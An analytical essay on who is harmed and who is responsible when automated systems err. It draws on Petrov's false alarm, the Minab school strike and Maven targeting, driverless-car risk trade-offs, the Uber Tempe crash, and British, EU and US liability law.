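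### Petrov: an officer rejects a false warning

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet bunker that monitored satellites for signs of a nuclear attack. An alarm indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Petrov's job was to alert his superiors, but he decided that the warning was false. "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles," he said later (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). He could not relax until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles would have landed. The satellite had mistaken sunlight on the tops of clouds for a launch, and RFE/RL reports that a program for filtering out such reflections had failed.

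Petrov recovered from the system's error, though how much harm this prevented is uncertain. RallyPoint's *Stanislav Petrov* cites a statement by Russia's mission to the UN that nuclear retaliation required confirmation from several sources, so someone else might have caught the mistake. Petrov believed that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack. If he was right, the safeguard was Petrov's own judgement, and the Soviet Union was lucky that he was on duty.

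Much like the crew of the Vincennes, Petrov dismissed what the instruments showed because it didn't fit his idea of how an enemy behaves, but he was right. A machine without such expectations would have avoided the crew's mistake but might have passed on the false alarm. Engineers could now program a rule that five missiles are too few to be a real attack, but an enemy who learned of the rule could start a war by launching only five.

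| Case | What the instruments showed | What people did | Place in the harm equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The correct altitude | Misreported it and fired | R, if a machine would have held fire |
| Patriot, 2003 | Two aircraft as missiles | Trusted the system | L, if an alert crew without the software would have recognised the aircraft |
| Petrov, 1983 | Five missiles that did not exist | Rejected the warning | L, if a machine would have passed it on |

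### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reports that the strike killed 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, though other counts differ slightly.

The fullest account of the causes is Bloomberg's report *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. A wall separated it from the compound by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded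 them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

Staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, entered the site and other possible targets into Maven, Palantir software that combines data from more than 150 sources. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and the officials did not know why.

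The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the school. If a review takes an hour, ten people working ten hours a day need ten days to check 1,000 targets, and one person needs 100 days. Another possible cause is that senior commanders reportedly bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was out of date. CNN reported this, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026).

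Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. It has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind each target, which has reportedly caught some anomalies. Maven reportedly ran Claude, an Anthropic AI model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's June article *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*.

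American officials have said much less in public. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in July that nobody might ever be able to say what happened. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the explosion to an American attack when he testified to the House of Representatives in May. The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

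Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised in March to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). By September the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but as of 27 November the Pentagon had not published its findings. The public therefore doesn't know what Maven displayed about the school, how long anyone spent checking it, or who approved the strike and on what evidence.

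Without those facts, nobody can say how much AI is to blame. The database was wrong years before the war, and it could also have misled people preparing the list by hand. But they would have had fewer targets to check and more time to notice a playground. The strike is strong evidence against assuming that a person's approval makes a target safe to attack, because approval does little to catch an error if that person relies on the same faulty record as the software.

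### Software that can only stop a strike

Arkin has suggested giving machines the decision not to fire. Palantir's new feature goes some way towards this, since it looks for reasons to reject a target that people have already chosen. Software that can only object to targets doesn't add any. Its main risk is that staff check less carefully because they expect it to catch their mistakes, as some apparently did with Maven. False objections could also get soldiers killed, because holding fire is a safe fallback when the target might be a school but not when a ship is under attack.

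An army could test in peacetime how well software catches schools and hospitals wrongly listed as military targets. Inspectors would add the coordinates of known schools and hospitals to practice target lists, label them as military sites, and count how many the staff caught alone, how many the software caught alone, and how many the two caught working together. If the software caught all of 300 planted sites, its true miss rate on similar sites would be at most about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Inspectors with security clearance could publish the rates without revealing any real targets. The test would provide the missing baseline for human error, but it could not show how the software would perform against an enemy who disguises military sites as schools.

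### What the US and China agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump himself spoke of "joint guardrails", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

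China's published account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement Bessent described appeared in no written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. An understanding from November 2024 was narrower but firmer. Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* reported that both governments' written accounts of that meeting said humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

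Bessent's phrase "any military decisions" would cover the choice of each target, whereas his "major military actions" might cover only the order to begin a campaign. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The strike on Minab would probably have satisfied even the broader wording, since people took part in choosing the target and launching the missiles.

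## Who is harmed and who is held responsible

Suppose driverless cars reduce a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 60, but 20 of those 60 people would have survived if humans had been driving. The cars have then saved 60 of the 100 people who would otherwise have died, and killed 20 others. Although fewer people died overall, the families of those 20 can still ask whether this was fair and who should be held responsible.

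### Sixty deaths instead of a hundred

Whether it was fair depends partly on whether anyone could have known in advance who was at risk. Suppose 900,000 of the city's million people travel mainly by car and the other 100,000 mainly on foot.

| | Deaths with human drivers | Driverless cars, risk spread evenly | Driverless cars, risk concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car travellers | 90 | 54 | 30 |
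| Pedestrians | 10 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 60 |

If the risk is spread evenly, everyone's chance of dying in a given year falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 16,700. The 20 were unlucky, but the change had lowered their risk too. If the risk is concentrated, car travellers' risk falls to 1 in 30,000 while pedestrians' risk triples.

People who think that only the total counts would accept either outcome. In their view, the 60 people saved matter as much as the 20 killed, even though nobody can tell who was saved, and there was no particular reason to think the old distribution of risk was fair. Someone who didn't know whether they would be travelling by car or on foot would choose the driverless cars, because their risk would fall by 40 percent. But people usually do know, and children and those who can't afford a car would face most of the extra danger and get little of the benefit.

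Others hold that no group should be made worse off. They would accept the even outcome and reject the concentrated one, in which pedestrians face more risk, without having agreed to it, so that other people can be safer. Applied strictly, this rule could block almost any improvement, because some group, such as people who cross one particular street at night, will nearly always be worse off. It can also produce false alarms. If a regulator checks 20 separate groups whose risk hasn't changed, using a test that wrongly finds harm 5 percent of the time, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one group will seem worse off. The rule works better if the regulator lists a few groups beforehand and, before considering a ban, makes the company fix the problem, for instance by slowing its cars near crossings.

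Neither view takes account of how the deaths happened. Suppose five of the 60 people died because managers ignored a fault that their engineers had reported. Many people would say this negligence is wrong however safe the cars are on average, just as a surgeon with an excellent record must still answer for leaving an instrument inside a patient. The company can compensate the families and repair the fault while its cars continue to save lives. Holding it responsible conflicts with reducing total deaths only if the penalties are so heavy that the company withdraws.

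### Positive risk balance and its limits

Positive risk balance requires only that total harm not rise. It owes much of its influence to an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry. The commission wrote in 2017 that officials should license automated driving only if it promised less harm than human driving. But it also put protecting individuals ahead of utilitarian calculation, and said that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

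In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that no category of road user should face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional ones. The EU's 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles concentrate instead on average risk, with a suggested limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, or one per 300 million miles at 30 mph.

Koopman treats positive risk balance as only one of several minimum requirements. He objects to any single score, even one that gives extra weight to pedestrians, because it lets a company offset danger to one group with safety for another. In one of his examples, robotaxi passengers face no risk, but the risk to pedestrians triples. American pedestrian deaths would rise from about 7,500 to 22,600 a year, yet total road deaths would fall by more than 40%.

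One of Koopman's other requirements covers what he calls risk hot spots, patterns of incidents with a common feature, such as a type of victim or a design flaw. Another, on negligence, is that a car should not behave in ways that could make a human driver lose their licence. He wants to count harm per person as well as per mile, since cheap robotaxis could draw passengers away from safer buses and trains.

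Robotaxi companies and their supporters reply that more people will die if extra conditions delay a safer car, and that other drivers cause most of the crashes involving robotaxis. Companies also assess more than average safety. Waymo's published safety case, for instance, is meant to show an absence of unreasonable risk, a standard engineers also use for ordinary cars. Koopman answers that this standard can identify specific defects but could miss generally poor driving. A fleet that drove like an average 18-year-old might have no specific defect that would justify a recall, yet it could make the roads more dangerous if it replaced older drivers. He also thinks blame is the wrong test, because a car that had time to avoid a crash should have done so even if someone else made the mistake.

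So far, Waymo's record doesn't show the conflict in the example. If its figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are right, the company would pass a rule that protected each of these groups. The categories are broad, though, and could hide a higher risk to children near schools. Koopman's limits would therefore lead to few extra deaths if regulators applied them to patterns in the records, but many more if a company had to rule out every possible hot spot before it could start.

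### Responsibility when nobody foresaw the error

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and could control it. A programmer who writes every rule can meet that condition. But if the machine changes its own rules as it learns, its maker may not be able to predict what it will do, and its operator may not be able to intervene in time. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody can justly be blamed.

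The argument is strongest for a kind of error that no careful developer would have expected. It is weaker when the developer could have predicted the general kind of error but not the exact one. A company may not know which pedestrian its software will fail to recognise, but it knows there will be some, and it can decide how the car should behave when recognition is uncertain.

Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing responsibility through five layers of human choice, according to *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* in The Brighter Side of News. People set the machine's goal, train it, decide where to use it, give it instructions, and monitor it afterwards. Someone may have been careless at any of these layers even if nobody chose the harmful output. This narrows the gap in responsibility, but if a different organisation handles each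 layer, each can blame the others.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples included Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where operators had to take over from automation that had left them poorly prepared. Kroll and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI, where common approaches to safety can push responsibility onto front-line developers and the people who use the product.

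### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what went wrong.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 350 feet away. The software labelled her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of how she had been moving. It therefore repeatedly predicted that she was standing still or travelling along the next lane, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

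Uber had limited how hard the software could brake. Even so, the car could have stopped in time if it had begun braking a little over two seconds before it reached her, which left the software about three seconds to recognise the danger. When the software finally detected an emergency, it was designed to wait one second before braking, because Uber worried about false alarms. It did not alert the supervisor when that second began. If a collision was unavoidable by the end of that second, the design did not allow full braking just to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking installed by Volvo, the car's manufacturer.

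Vasquez was looking down towards her phone for much of this time. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Fortune (2019) reported that she had been watching a video, that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one in the five months before the crash, and that the unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

| Who or what | What investigators found | Outcome in court |
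|---|---|---|
| The software | It never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian or predicted her path | |
| Uber | It assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and did too little about complacency | Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges; it settled with the family |
| Vasquez | Her distraction was the probable cause, and she would probably have had time to react | She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation |

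The investigators also listed Herzberg's decision, possibly affected by drugs, to cross outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Prosecutors originally charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the judge accepted the plea agreement more than five years after the crash.

Like the critical reason in crash surveys, the NTSB's explanation started with the person who had the last chance to prevent the accident. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and US law bars its reports from suits for damages. But anyone who reads only the first line of its conclusion will think the driver caused the crash and the company merely contributed.

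Elish's idea fits this case only in part. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in an Arizona law journal, questions whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. That doubt is reasonable for supervisors in general, but Vasquez had several seconds and was not watching the road, which was her job. She deserved some of the blame. But the NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and Uber had removed the second employee and disabled Volvo's automatic braking, either of which might have compensated for it. Punishing her did nothing to protect pedestrians from other supervisors who get bored.

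Matthias's responsibility gap hardly applies to the Uber crash. Nobody at Uber could have predicted the exact sequence of labels, but its engineers knew that the software was unfinished and chose the one-second delay. The people and choices behind the crash were fairly easy to identify, yet only the person in the car faced a criminal charge.

### How the law assigns error

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to prevent this outcome. Before a car can legally drive itself, a company must take responsibility for how it drives. Someone in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while the system is in control. They must still take over when the system properly signals them to, and they stay responsible for matters such as insurance. If nobody in the car has to be ready to drive, a licensed operator must oversee it. The Act requires safety principles under which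 automated cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver. Companies also commit a crime if they withhold important safety information from the regulator, as Cruise did in the United States.

The British rules treat compensation separately. Under an earlier Act from 2018, the insurer pays a person hurt by a car that was driving itself, so the victim doesn't have to find the fault in the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The government has planned to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

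The EU's new product liability directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect it introduces through an update. But an error is not automatically a defect. A car that makes a rare mistake may still be as safe as people are entitled to expect, in which case the victim gets no compensation under the directive.

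The United States has no national standard for how well a computer must drive. Regulators can order recalls, but compensation depends mostly on state law. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told Congress that this can leave victims worse off. Someone hit by a person who runs a red light can sue for careless driving, but someone hit by a computer driver that does the same may have to prove that the product was defective, which can require expensive experts and access to the code. He proposed that a computer driver should owe others the same duty of care as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible for any breach. The victim would then only have to show that the computer ran the red light.

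Most of the new American proposals concern AI in general rather than cars. The draft SAFE AI Act covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Its sponsors also want civil penalties, an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and freedom for states to adopt stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Congress has not passed the bill, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

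Other bills divide responsibility differently. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold developers liable for hacking by AI agents if the developers knew, or had reason to know, of the danger and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Their bill also covers people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. By contrast, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would protect developers who disclose how their systems work, while doctors, engineers and other professionals would remain liable for errors in their work, The Independent reports.

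| Law or proposal | Who answers for the machine's error | What has to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| British Acts of 2018 and 2024 | The insurer pays first; the authorised company answers for the driving | The car caused harm while driving itself |
| EU product liability directive | The manufacturer, including a software maker | A defect that caused harm, though a court may presume it |
| US state law | The driver, operator or manufacturer, depending on the case | Usually carelessness or a defect |
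| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The developer of a frontier model | An unintended action against a third party |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | The developer or operator of an AI agent | Missing precautions, or recklessness |
| Lummis's bill | The professional, if the developer made its disclosures | An error in the professional's work |

Lummis's approach makes sense when a professional can check the output, as an engineer often can by recalculating a load. It is much less fair to a doctor who can't easily check a diagnosis and whom the law could turn into a moral crumple zone. Companies can produce the same result by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its system's mistakes.

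### Does liability reduce error?

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, although experts doubt that existing law covers agents that act against their users' wishes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Senator Hawley told a hearing that developers who knew they would be liable would "pay a little bit more attention" to training their models, MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports. That is plausible, but it is a prediction. A company that cares only about money will correct a fault if:

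cost of correction < accidents prevented × damages per accident × chance of having to pay

Suppose correcting a fault would cost a company $30 million and prevent four deaths, and a court would award $10 million for each death. If the company always has to pay, it saves $10 million by correcting the fault. If it pays in only half the cases, because some families can't prove a defect, leaving the fault alone is $10 million cheaper. Koopman warned Congress that forced private arbitration can have the same effect. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, would therefore ban forced arbitration and cancel contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's losses.

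Evidence from older fields on whether liability prevents errors is mixed. Between 2003 and 2005, five US states limited some of the damages that patients could win for medical negligence. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found in 2022 that hospital safety in those states then gradually worsened compared with states that had not changed their laws. This suggests that liability had been preventing some errors.

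Small aircraft seem to show the reverse. A 1994 law protected manufacturers from most lawsuits over aircraft more than 18 years old. In 2012, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that aircraft became less likely to crash once they passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay.

The two results are compatible if liability works best when it falls on whoever can still prevent the accident. A hospital can change how it treats patients, whereas the maker of a 20-year-old aircraft can do little about how its owner flies it. The maker of a driverless taxi controls the software every day, and there is no driver who might become careless, so the case for making it liable is strong. The case is weaker for a car that needs supervision, because a driver who expects the manufacturer to pay may watch the road less closely.

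Liability could also slow the spread of a safer machine. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that strict liability, which applies even to a careful company, only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. But human drivers often don't pay for theirs. Many US states require insurance of only about $25,000 for each person injured. If the families in the city's 100 fatal crashes received only that minimum, drivers would pay $2.5 million. If a company paid $10 million for each of the 60 deaths that remained, its bill would be $600 million, although fewer people had died. One remedy is to require human drivers to carry more insurance, so that they pay for more of the harm they cause.

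After the Tempe crash, Uber restored Volvo's emergency braking, kept an object's tracking record when the software reclassified it, and allowed full braking to make a collision less severe. It told investigators that the new software would have begun braking for Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian who was killed, more than four seconds before the impact. But Uber faced a federal investigation, terrible publicity and a claim from Herzberg's family at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to liability.

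Researchers could study the effect of liability laws by measuring how long companies take to correct a known fault. Waymo finished repairing its cars eight weeks after the first known case of one illegally passing a school bus. If companies had to report both dates for every serious fault, researchers could check whether repairs became faster after a change in the law, and whether they sped up more at companies the law covered than at others. Comparing American states with different liability laws wouldn't reveal much, because a company usually runs the same software in all of them.
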